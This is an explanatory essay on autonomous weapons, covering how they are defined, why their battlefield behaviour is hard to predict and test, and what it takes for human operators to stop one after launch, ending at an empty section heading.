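# Autonomous weapons in battle: can their behavior be predicted, and can people stop them once launched?

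## What autonomous weapons are and what is in dispute

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person activates it. Navies have had such guns for decades to shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and a few newer weapons fly out and search for targets. Diplomats, soldiers and campaigners have argued about autonomous weapons since the early 2010s. Much of the argument concerns law and morality, but a large part concerns the practical questions of whether the people who launch such a weapon can know what it will do, and whether they can stop it if they are wrong.

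Weapons that steer themselves differ in how specifically the person launching them chooses the target. A fighter pilot who fires an AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, usually cannot see the enemy aircraft, but has found it on long-range radar and chosen to destroy it. The missile then steers itself to that aircraft. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) contrasts the AMRAAM with the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a single-use flying weapon that can wait over an area before it dives on a target). The Harpy homes in on a certain type of radar, and it can search for several hours, according to *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019). A commander who launches one chooses an area, a time and a type of target, but does not know which radar the weapon will hit or what will be next to it. The commander therefore risks hitting something that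 fits the target type but is not worth destroying.

### Definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." To engage a target is to attack it. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of the word "human". The change matters little because the glossary still describes an operator as a person.

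Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous only if it picks the target itself. A drone that flies itself, recognizes tanks and ranks them by importance is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses which tank to hit.

Other bodies define autonomous weapons differently. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asks whether a weapon performs the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. By that test, even a landmine can count as a crude autonomous weapon. The Pentagon excludes mines from its policy. The UN has no agreed definition. In 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty forum where states discuss these weapons, asked a group of government experts to work on one, and the experts were still debating draft wording in 2025.

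People define the term differently partly because they have different worries. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, makes this point about six working definitions then in use, five from governments and one from the ICRC. Someone worried about future machines that learn can write a definition that covers no weapon now in service, while someone worried about losing control over where force lands will want to include old, simple weapons. The choice of verb also matters. Horowitz observes that if a homing torpedo or missile "selects" its target, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

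### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes three arrangements. With a human *in the loop*, the machine performs a task and waits for approval before continuing. With a human *on the loop*, it continues unless the person watching halts it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time.

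A weapon under the first arrangement is semi-autonomous, meaning that it attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. A weapon under the second is a supervised autonomous weapon. The Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they too can attack without further input after activation. American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although American officials often say it does.

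The same weapon can switch between these arrangements within an afternoon. Many warships carry close-in defense guns such as the American Phalanx. Normally an operator identifies incoming missiles or aircraft and fires at them. When too many arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the computer picks the targets and shoots, while the operator keeps an override switch. Policy can also limit a weapon to less autonomy than it is capable of, so its capabilities alone don't show how an army is using it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can find and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

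The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Under the Pentagon's wording, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may choose a "specific target group" instead of a single target. This could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as all tanks of a given model. Just Security describes a case where this distinction is hard to apply. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a tank formation, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the formation the commander approved as a target no longer exists. The question is whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks, on the assumption that these are the same ones. If they do, they are doing roughly what a Harpy does, even though the term "semi-autonomous"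 implies that a person chose the targets.

### Autonomous does not mean sophisticated

A simple weapon can be more autonomous than a sophisticated one. A pressure mine, which is about as simple as a weapon can be, explodes under anything heavy enough to trigger it. Nobody supervises it or can call it back, so it is at the lowest end of the scale of human control. A drone that has learned to recognize vehicles from thousands of images is far more sophisticated, but it is only semi-autonomous if it needs a person's permission before every attack.

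In ordinary speech, people tend to call a simple trigger device "automatic" and a complicated rule-following one "automated", and some keep "autonomous" for machines that learn. Scharre argues that no clear boundaries separate these words, and that a system's complexity is independent of both its task and the kind of human control over it. In his example, a mechanical thermostat runs out of the loop whenever its owner leaves home. If it is connected to a phone, it becomes a supervised system while the owner is looking at the screen and can change the setting.

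Complexity also affects how well people can predict what a machine will do. Engineers build more complex machines because they can handle more situations, but their behavior is harder to foresee. The owner of a self-driving car cannot say in advance exactly when it will brake or turn on a crowded street, because the car has to work that out as it drives. Simple machines are easier to predict, but also easier to defeat or confuse. Even a simple weapon can cause unexpected harm, because a user who knows exactly what it responds to may still not know what it will hit. Horowitz says that the Harpy has no complicated algorithm that makes it inherently unpredictable, and that it will destroy its target whether the radar stands on a military base or on top of a school.

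### Effective control

According to Scharre, effective control requires that the operator be able to predict what the system will do where it is used, and correct it when it does something else. The operator must also be able to predict the conditions under which the system will fail, so as to keep it out of them. The operator loses control when the system stops behaving as the operator intends, whether because of a software bug, an enemy hacker or the operator's own mistake.

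Being able to predict a weapon's behavior can partly make up for being unable to stop it, and vice versa. Once a Harpy can no longer be recalled, its commander must rely entirely on the forecast made before launch. The commander can improve that forecast by shrinking the search area, shortening the flight or waiting until no civilians are near. Scharre thought in 2016 that militaries could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in some such settings, for example undersea, if they restricted them tightly in time and space.

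Nobody can list beforehand everything a more complex drone will meet while searching a town, so safety depends on the person watching it. That person has to notice an error, understand it and act before the harm is done, which is difficult. Scharre compares this role to that of the driver of an autonomous car, who is a real safeguard when attentive and moving slowly but has only an illusion of control when inattentive at highway speed in dense traffic.

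Suppose a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every thirty seconds, and its operator needs two minutes to recognize the fault and halt it. The weapon would make about four wrong attacks in that time. If the radio link failed, it would keep attacking until it ran out of munitions. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. He sees the serious risk in systems that have high damage potential and are hard to predict. In his view, most complex systems may behave well most of the time, but their users cannot verify that they will do so under every condition they might meet.

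Official definitions do not always cover both parts of Scharre's account. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is the second part. The memorandum has separate entries for reliability and robustness, but those are properties of a machine, and the user of a robust weapon may still be unable to say what it will attack on a given mission.

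When control of a weapon fails, the result may be what the Pentagon calls an *unintended engagement*, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon can therefore cause an unintended engagement even if it works as designed, as a Harpy could if it struck a working enemy radar on a school roof. The Pentagon's list of possible causes of failure ranges from coding errors to jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

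### Why militaries want autonomy

The most immediate reason to make weapons autonomous is jamming, which can cut the radio link between a drone and its remote pilot. Just Security describes two responses to jamming from the war in Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukrainian operators attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones that could adjust their course and strike after losing the signal, although people had selected the targets. Russia had deployed the V2U that February. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

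Speed is an older reason. The ship-defense guns, for example, face missiles that can arrive faster than a person can assign a shot to each. The third reason is numbers. Klare reports that naval analysts believe hundreds of robotic vessels might cost as much as one modern destroyer. They would be harder to target, and losing a dozen would matter less. The Pentagon is now organizing around that idea. It plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027, to build cheap unmanned systems in quantity (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Unmanned systems don't have to be autonomous, but a force with thousands of drones will not have a spare pilot for each, and Anduril already advertises teams of drones under a single human operator.

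Klare notes that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, warned in 2018 that the American military might feel compelled to build fully autonomous weapons if its enemies fielded comparable ones.

The same conditions that lead militaries to adopt autonomy also make it difficult for people to correct a weapon's behavior: the link is down, there is no time, or one person is watching too many machines. A military that adopts autonomy for these reasons will therefore be relying on its predictions of what the weapon will do when people are least able to correct it.

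### The claims and the positions

Critics make three claims that evidence can help to settle. The first is that autonomous weapons will do things in combat that their users did not foresee. Klare argues that no amount of training can prepare an algorithm for all the hazards of a battlefield. Horowitz sets out the reply that armies have little reason to deploy an unpredictable weapon, since it would be less effective, and that human soldiers are an imperfect standard, because they kill wrongly out of rage, revenge and exhaustion.

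Some people also say that operators may be unable to stop a weapon that is going wrong. Everyone agrees that designers can fit an override switch, but they disagree about whether a person will realize in time that they need to use it.

The remaining claim is that the first state to use autonomous weapons in combat may change what other states accept, and may make a conflict more likely to escalate in ways nobody intended. Klare imagines American drone swarms searching for missile submarines, and a Russian or Chinese government launching its missiles because it fears losing them. According to Horowitz, countries have used automatic ship-defense guns for decades without opposition. It is unclear whether that tolerance would extend to weapons that go out and search for targets.

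The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and any autonomous weapon used against people. It would regulate the rest by limiting their targets and where and for how long they operate. Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty that combines prohibitions and regulations. Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's policy as an official, is among those who prefer to rely on existing law and testing. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he expressed trust that the military will put reliability first. The campaign Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporting states, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, during the CCW's conference in November 2026. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia were opposed, according to JURIST's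 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

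## Why behavior in battle is hard to predict: the theoretical case

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, distinguishes two kinds of predictability. *Technical predictability*, which is what engineers usually mean by the word, is how consistently a system performs its task under given conditions. *Operational predictability*, which is what commanders tend to mean, is how well a system's users can say in advance what, where and when it will attack in a particular mission.

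### A weapon can work perfectly and still surprise its user

A loitering munition might search for one model of air-defense truck and identify it correctly 999 times in 1,000. Its technical predictability would be excellent. Suppose a commander sends it over forty square kilometers of farmland, where intelligence officers think between two and six of these trucks are hidden. The commander cannot say which truck the weapon will find, when it will dive, or whether the truck will be in a field or beside a clinic, because all of that depends on where the enemy parked that morning. The weapon would be working as designed even if it hit a truck beside a clinic.

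This gap exists because forecasting the attack requires knowing where the truck is. Commanders use weapons that search because they lack this information. If they had it, they could fire an ordinary missile at that spot.

Conversely, an old bomb that fails to explode one time in ten has poor technical predictability, but a crew that drops it accurately on an isolated bunker knows what it will hit.

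Wallach (2016) told the CCW states in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and that one could in theory express degrees of predictability as a probability. That works fairly well for technical predictability, but operational predictability is harder to quantify because it depends on the place and the user as well as the weapon. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, say that predictability is not universally measurable and varies with the surroundings and with how well the operators understand the system. For example, the same munition is easier to predict over open sea than over a town, and a crew that has fired it fifty times will predict its behavior better than a crew that received it last week.

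### Too many combinations to test

Some unexpected behavior comes from software errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of these rates would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's code, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and the work took teams of engineers.

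Most software errors do no harm because the circumstances that would trigger them never arise, but testers cannot try every set of circumstances. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the satellite signal is good or whether the sun is behind the target, produce more than a billion combinations. The office of the US Air Force's chief scientist concluded in 2015 that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22s, which are crewed fighters, whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on the F-22's first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

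Wallach pointed out that each corrected error and each new feature can change a system's behavior in ways that only further extensive testing would reveal. Wallach thinks no military can afford that much testing for systems it continually upgrades.

### Surroundings unlike the training data

Many newer weapons use machine learning to recognize targets. Engineers feed the software many labeled images, and a training procedure adjusts it until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes a rule that separates a tank from a tractor. The software works on scenes that resemble those images, but its performance can drop quickly on other scenes, even when the difference is one that a person would consider irrelevant. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this brittleness and gives the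 example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

Careful developers can also cause this problem without noticing. Suppose a military trains a weapon on images from many climates but holds its field trials only in temperate Europe. Engineers adjust the software after each trial, and the results keep improving. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, these adjustments may fit the weapon to European conditions and make it worse in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical images.

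UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) also names poor, missing or biased data as a source of unpredictable outcomes, including violations of international law. Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021) uses its title for failures that are sure to happen but that nobody can anticipate individually. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates how these differ from failures found in testing. If testing shows that a camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look out for that error. But soldiers have no reason to doubt an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people until after the shooting, if the error never appeared in testing.

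### Classifiers that nobody can read

Engineers could look for such errors more efficiently if they could read what a trained system has learned. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) explains why engineers usually can't. A system is opaque *in practice* if it has too many internal connections for people to work through, though they could understand it given enough time. It is opaque *in principle* if nobody, including its developers, can understand it. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Developers may also replace a model with a retrained version within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed it.

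These systems can make mistakes very unlike human ones. Scharre describes a 2015 study of image classifiers that generally identified objects as well as people do, but also labeled patterns of static and wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. A colleague could foresee that a soldier might mistake a tractor for a tank in fog, but few people would think to check whether a machine labels static as an animal. Image classifiers have improved a great deal since 2015, so their errors are rarer, but rare errors are harder to find by testing.

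Wood and Rebera give an example of what opacity means for a weapon. A security service uses an opaque system to flag possible threats, and it flags an unarmed person. Someone checks the video and sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, nobody checks. Users would normally keep a weapon away from the conditions in which it makes mistakes, but with an opaque system they may not know what those conditions are.

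Engineers can prove mathematically that some conventional software will behave as specified. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) noted that nobody could yet do this for machine learning systems. Researchers have since proved limited properties of some neural networks. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the system must never do, and nobody can state exactly what a civilian looks like in camera images.

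### Enemies who look for the flaw

Unlike an airliner or a nuclear power plant, a weapon in war faces an enemy who is trying to make it fail. Scharre writes that the enemy can hack the weapon's software, "spoof" it with false data, or exploit its predictable responses, which he calls behavioral hacking. For example, if a weapon always dives at the strongest radar signal of a certain type, the enemy can put a cheap transmitter in an empty field to waste the weapon, or next to a hospital to draw the strike there.

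UNIDIR observed in 2016 that a commander would presumably not want friendly autonomous weapons to act too predictably, because the enemy could then counter them more easily. Ideally, only a weapon's own side could predict its behavior, but that is hard to maintain once the enemy has watched many attacks or recovered a weapon that failed to explode.

People fall for decoys and false messages too, but Scharre argues that they can also question their instructions. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces may conclude that it is a ruse, and one who receives the coordinates of their own base as a target can dismiss them as a mistake. A machine without a wider understanding of the battle will follow its programming.

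### Systems that react to one another

Weapons that behave well alone may behave differently in a group. Each drone in a swarm reacts to the others, and its reaction changes what they detect. Spazian and colleagues warn that such hidden interactions can create feedback loops, and that they may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning.

A military can test its own autonomous weapons together but not with an enemy's, because neither side will share its software. The two sides' weapons may therefore first interact in battle. Rival trading firms also keep their programs secret, and those programs worsened a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

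### The same flaw in every weapon

A *common-mode failure* occurs when one flaw or event makes many systems fail in the same way at once. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had protection against earthquakes, flooding and loss of power. In 2011, the plant lost grid power during an earthquake that also sent waves of more than 40 feet over its 30-foot flood walls. The water knocked out 12 of its 13 backup generators. Having many generators helped little because the same wave could reach most of them.

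Identical weapons running identical software share their flaws. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1 percent chance of attacking a wrong target on any given day. If they err independently, about ten will do so on an average day, and the chance that all 1,000 will is practically zero. But if every error comes from a particular kind of haze that appears on one day in a hundred, all 1,000 drones will err on that day and none will on the other ninety-nine. The average is still ten errors a day, but a commander could easily use these drones for two months, see no errors, and conclude that they were safe.

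Scharre thinks that human variety protects armies against failures of this kind. Soldiers often make mistakes, but thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one at the same time. This protection is imperfect because soldiers share orders and training, and copies of a program have even less protection. A military could recover some variety by buying weapons with independently written software, although those programs might still share training data or assumptions.

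### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more general reason to expect surprises. In his 1984 theory of *normal accidents*, he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means they have so little slack that a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called the accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though they may be rare.

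His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Scharre retells. It began when moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which then shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve in their water line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down but stayed hot, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam but failed to close again. Its indicator light failed too, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping.

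All of this took 13 seconds. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators did not know which instruments to trust. They found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion. Each fault was minor and preventable, and the damage came from a combination that nobody had foreseen.

UNIDIR's 2016 paper explains why adding backups as a remedy can make matters worse. Each backup is another part that can fail or interact with the rest, and it can make the system harder for operators to understand. People may also take more risks when they believe a backup will save them.

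The rival *high reliability theory* offers a more hopeful view. Its supporters point to organizations such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centers, which have fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work. They credit good design, constant training and a preoccupation with what could go wrong. Perrow's side replies that organizations always have goals besides safety and cannot train for events they have not imagined. UNIDIR doubts that high reliability methods would work well for autonomous weapons. Those methods rely on alert people who catch small problems early, and an autonomous weapon operates largely without such people. A commander may even give up the ability to monitor the weapon in order to keep radio silence and hide an attack.

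Normal accident theory is of limited help to a military trying to predict accidents. Scharre acknowledges that designers often cannot predict how frequent such accidents will be, and an accident that is inevitable "eventually" might happen next week or in a century. Nuclear power and spaceflight have also become safer since the 1970s. The theory does not apply equally to every autonomous weapon. A munition with one sensor and one simple rule is not very complex, although the network of radars, data links and command software around it may be.

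### What a clean test record proves

The natural response to this unpredictability is to test a weapon until its users can trust it, and simple arithmetic shows how much testing that would take. Suppose a weapon has a fixed probability *p* of making a wrong attack each time it encounters an object, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* encounters without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

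If testers see no failures in *n* trials, they can calculate how high the failure rate, *p*, could plausibly be. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and a common convention is to set the limit of plausibility at 5 percent, so they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

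After 3,000 trials without an error, testers can say only that the weapon probably errs less than about once in 1,000 encounters. The true error rate may be much lower, but the tests do not show that. If an army deploys 1,000 of these weapons and each encounters 100 objects, the clean test record is compatible with almost 100 wrong attacks in those 100,000 encounters.

To show in the same way that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Even at a rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent encounters is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. A war can involve that many encounters. After American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a Pentagon task force noted that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

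The count also starts again whenever the weapon changes. If engineers alter the software after a failed trial, the earlier trials no longer count because they tested a different version. A developer who retrained a model every month would need 3,000 new trials without a failure each month to keep claiming a failure rate below one in 1,000. Wallach considered it impossible to retest a system that is constantly learning, since it has no fixed *p* to measure.

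The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and represent the conditions of use, and neither assumption holds in war. Trials that share the same conditions are not independent. Running a drone 3,000 times on one range in clear weather shows a lot about how often its parts break at random, but not how it behaves in haze. The trials may also not represent the conditions of use, because a military can only guess where it will fight next and what the enemy will bring. Once the enemy finds a decoy that works, they will keep using it, and an error that was one in a million on the test range may become routine.

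Makers of civilian machines can at least test them where people will use them. UNIDIR noted in 2016 that Google had driven its autonomous cars more than two million kilometers on real roads and still wanted considerably more testing before selling them. It was hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons that choose their own targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that current certification procedures were developed for conventional weapons and offer few measures suited to AI. They also worry that governments may look for conflicts in which to test new systems.

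Testers can search for errors deliberately as well as waiting for them to turn up at random. They can have people play the enemy and look for weaknesses, and they can run millions of missions in simulation, although a simulation includes only the haze and decoys its designers thought to add. If a mechanism is simple, testers can also reason from its design. An engineer who knows that a fuse responds only to pressure can be confident that it will ignore a radio signal without running three million trials.

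### Predictable within limits

According to Scharre, complex autonomous systems may behave well under most conditions, so it is a misunderstanding to call them "unpredictable". The difficulty for users is knowing where those conditions end.

A modest weapon with well-understood limits may be safer to use than a more capable weapon whose limits nobody has found. Similarly, a truck driver who knows that a bridge can carry ten tons can use it safely, and is better informed than a driver who knows only that every truck so far has made it across, even if the second driver's bridge is stronger.

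Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, but not why. Explanations of its inner workings mainly help the engineers who design and repair it. Wood compares sophisticated AI to animals used in combat, whose handlers can learn to predict them without fully understanding them. This is a fair point about opacity, but a handler learns from long experience with the same animal. The comparison is weaker when developers replace a model every few months, or when it is used somewhere for the first time.

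### Simple targets in empty places

Another reply is to restrict what the weapon attacks and where. Wood points out that the vast majority of autonomous weapons now in service use clear criteria and mostly contain no AI. Some home in on radar emissions. Others detect heavy vehicles by their sound or ground vibrations, and ship-defense guns identify threats mainly by speed and heading. Wood also assumes that responsible militaries will set such weapons cautiously, accepting that they will miss some real targets to avoid attacking wrong ones.

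Spazian and colleagues similarly conclude from UNIDIR's research that a weapon that carries out every step of a mission autonomously is probably not feasible, militarily desirable or legal. They think limited autonomy for specific tasks and conditions could be feasible and lawful. Even Wallach, who called for a broad prohibition, allowed that a few exceptions might be warranted.

Much of the theoretical case does not apply to a weapon under these restrictions. With a simple target criterion, testers have fewer combinations to check and no learned classifier to interpret. If the area contains only military targets, it also matters less which one the weapon finds. But a military needs both restrictions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe older weapons such as the Harpy as predictable because their tracking functions are simple. These weapons are technically predictable, but a Harpy's user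 may still not know whether the radar it finds will be on a school roof.

Simple criteria are also easy for an enemy to imitate, and the restrictions exclude many of the uses that make autonomy attractive. Armies want weapons that can find camouflaged vehicles near towns after losing their radio link. In 2016, UNIDIR expected that the capabilities militaries want would probably require machine learning, because fixed rules would not be enough. These limits therefore work better for weapons like those navies have used for decades than for the ones now in development.

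Wood and Rebera would rely more on the people who deploy these weapons, arguing that users with good practical judgment can employ even opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about how the systems work. An experienced officer, for example, may sense that a weapon is wrong for a place without being able to state a rule that explains why. However, Wood and Rebera also describe judgment as a finite resource, and even good judgment cannot reveal a flaw that has never appeared.

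### Soldiers are hard to predict too

Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* argues that critics often compare these weapons with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees clearly and thinks calmly. Human Rights Watch had used the example of children who point toy guns at a soldier while their frightened mother runs toward them, and argued that a person would understand the scene better than a machine would. In Heller's more realistic version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and has recently seen a friend die. The boys are fifteen, and there is fighting all around. This soldier may well misread the mother's face or fire by reflex.

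Heller supports the argument with psychological research. In one experiment, military cadets saw a picture of a face and then had to decide quickly whether a man was holding a gun or a harmless object such as a drill. They mistakenly chose to shoot an unarmed man more often when the face was that of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing. In another experiment, naval air-defense officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios. They gave too much weight to evidence that supported their conclusions and ignored how reliable their sources were. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees. Heller reports that attempts to train people out of such biases have mostly failed, partly because the mental processes are unconscious.

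Soldiers are opaque as well, because their commanders cannot inspect their reasoning and the soldiers may be unable to give a true account of it. Heller adds that the people who program and activate an autonomous weapon do so before the fighting starts, when they are less frightened and rushed.

The argument refutes any claim that people are reliable and machines are not, but it does not show that machines are more predictable. Heller's experiments measure human failings without testing a weapon on the same tasks, and the article's central claim is that machines will *eventually* comply with the laws of war better than people do. People who program a weapon before the battle are calmer than a soldier under fire, but they know less about what the weapon will face.

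The experiments weaken Scharre's point about human variety, because many people in them tended toward the same mistake. But a shared prejudice only makes an error more common among soldiers, while a software flaw can make every weapon with that software commit the error at the same moment. Autonomous weapons could therefore make fewer wrong attacks than soldiers on average and still carry a greater risk of many wrong attacks in a single day. Armies also have long experience of how tired and frightened people fail and can plan for it, but they have no comparable record for a recently retrained model.

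## What it takes to stop a weapon after launch

Someone who has misjudged what a weapon will do can still prevent the harm by stopping it in time. Scharre describes a case where this worked, during NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. The crew of an American F-15E fired an AGM-130, which has an infrared camera in its nose and is steered by a crew member in the aircraft, at the reported position of a Serbian radar. Only twelve seconds before impact did the picture become clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steering the weapon turned it into an empty field several hundred meters away. The recording later showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

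The AGM-130 is not autonomous, and the officer was already watching the picture and steering. The operator of an autonomous weapon has to do the same things, which is harder for someone who is not already watching and steering.

### Five steps in a row

Stopping a weapon takes five steps, and if any of them fails, the attack goes ahead. The operator has to notice that the weapon is doing something wrong, understand what is happening, decide to intervene, and send the order, and the weapon then has to carry it out.

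The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) sets three conditions for supervision to work: continuous situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a radio link or a physical switch. The operator needs situational awareness to notice and understand an error. The mechanism transmits the operator's command and makes the weapon respond to it. Because each step must wait for the one before, the time available has to cover all of them.

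Whether operators notice a problem depends on what they can see. The F-15E crew had a camera pointed at the target, but an operator who sees targets only as symbols on a radar screen would not have seen the steeple. Operators also tend to accept a machine's output (automation bias), and they may be watching several machines at once. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) cites a staffing formula by two robotics researchers, Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke: one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. By that formula, ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people, whereas manufacturers advertise teams of drones under a single operator.

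Even an alert operator may learn of a fault only when the weapon hits the wrong target. Scharre therefore describes the human supervisor as a fail-safe who limits the damage but cannot always prevent the first error.

Operators may notice a problem long before they understand it. Those at Three Mile Island knew within seconds that something was wrong, but took more than two hours to find the open valve.

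Deciding whether to intervene may also be difficult, because stopping a machine is not always the safest option. The ICRC notes that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and that a self-driving car that brakes suddenly on a busy highway may cause a crash. A warship's crew faces a similar problem if the ship's defense gun fires at a friendly aircraft during a missile attack, because switching the gun off protects the aircraft but exposes the ship to the missiles.

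Once the operator has decided to stop the weapon, the order has to reach it. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response ranges from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the link. The weapon's software must also still work well enough to carry out the order. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that a software "kill switch" is useless if the link has failed or the system no longer responds to commands. An enemy who has hacked a weapon to make it attack the wrong targets would presumably disable the kill switch too.

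Today's ship-defense guns are easier to stop than a drone a hundred kilometers away, because their controls connect by wire and the crew can walk over and disable the gun by hand if the software fails. A weapon that does not respond to its operators' commands can cause trouble even if it never fires again. Scharre compares it to a mad guard dog, since friendly forces would have to keep out of its way.

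The ICRC suggests designing weapons to alert the operator before each attack and then wait long enough for a person to step in. This could work for a drone that hunts parked trucks, because a minute's wait would rarely matter, but not for a gun that has only seconds to hit an incoming missile.

### How much damage a delay allows

Scharre says a weapon's damage potential depends partly on the inherent hazard of each attack, which is much greater for a 2,000-pound bomb than for a taser. It also depends on the delay before anyone corrects a fault, the rate of attack, the amount of ammunition, and the distance the weapon can cover. Because identical weapons are likely to share a flaw, Scharre says militaries should add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type operating at one time.

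Leaving aside hazard and reach, suppose *N* drones develop the same fault. Each attacks *r* times a minute and carries *m* munitions, and the operators need *t* minutes to stop them. Each drone makes *r* × *t* wrong attacks unless it runs out of munitions first, so the total is *N* × *r* × *t*, up to a maximum of *N* × *m*.

Suppose ten drones carry six munitions each, and each drone uses one in a wrong attack every 30 seconds. If the operators stop them after one minute, the drones will have made 20 wrong attacks. For a four-minute delay, the formula gives 80, but the drones carry only 60 munitions and will have used them all after three minutes. Stopping them at four minutes would therefore prevent no attacks.

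This is a worst case, since it assumes that every drone always finds something to attack and that every attack is wrong, but it shows which changes would help. Cutting the delay from ten minutes to four would prevent none of the 60 wrong attacks. Cutting it to two minutes would reduce the total to 40. Slowing each drone to one attack a minute, with the delay still at four minutes, would also reduce it to 40. Loading three munitions instead of six would reduce it to 30, without anyone having to react faster.

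Requiring approval for each attack reduces the number of wrong attacks more than any of these measures. If the operators mistakenly approved one target for each of the ten drones, saw the results and refused all further requests, the drones would make ten wrong attacks. Scharre compares a person in this role to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast, because the person keeps one error from automatically leading to the next. The benefit disappears if the operators approve every request without checking it.

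### The same fault in four weapons

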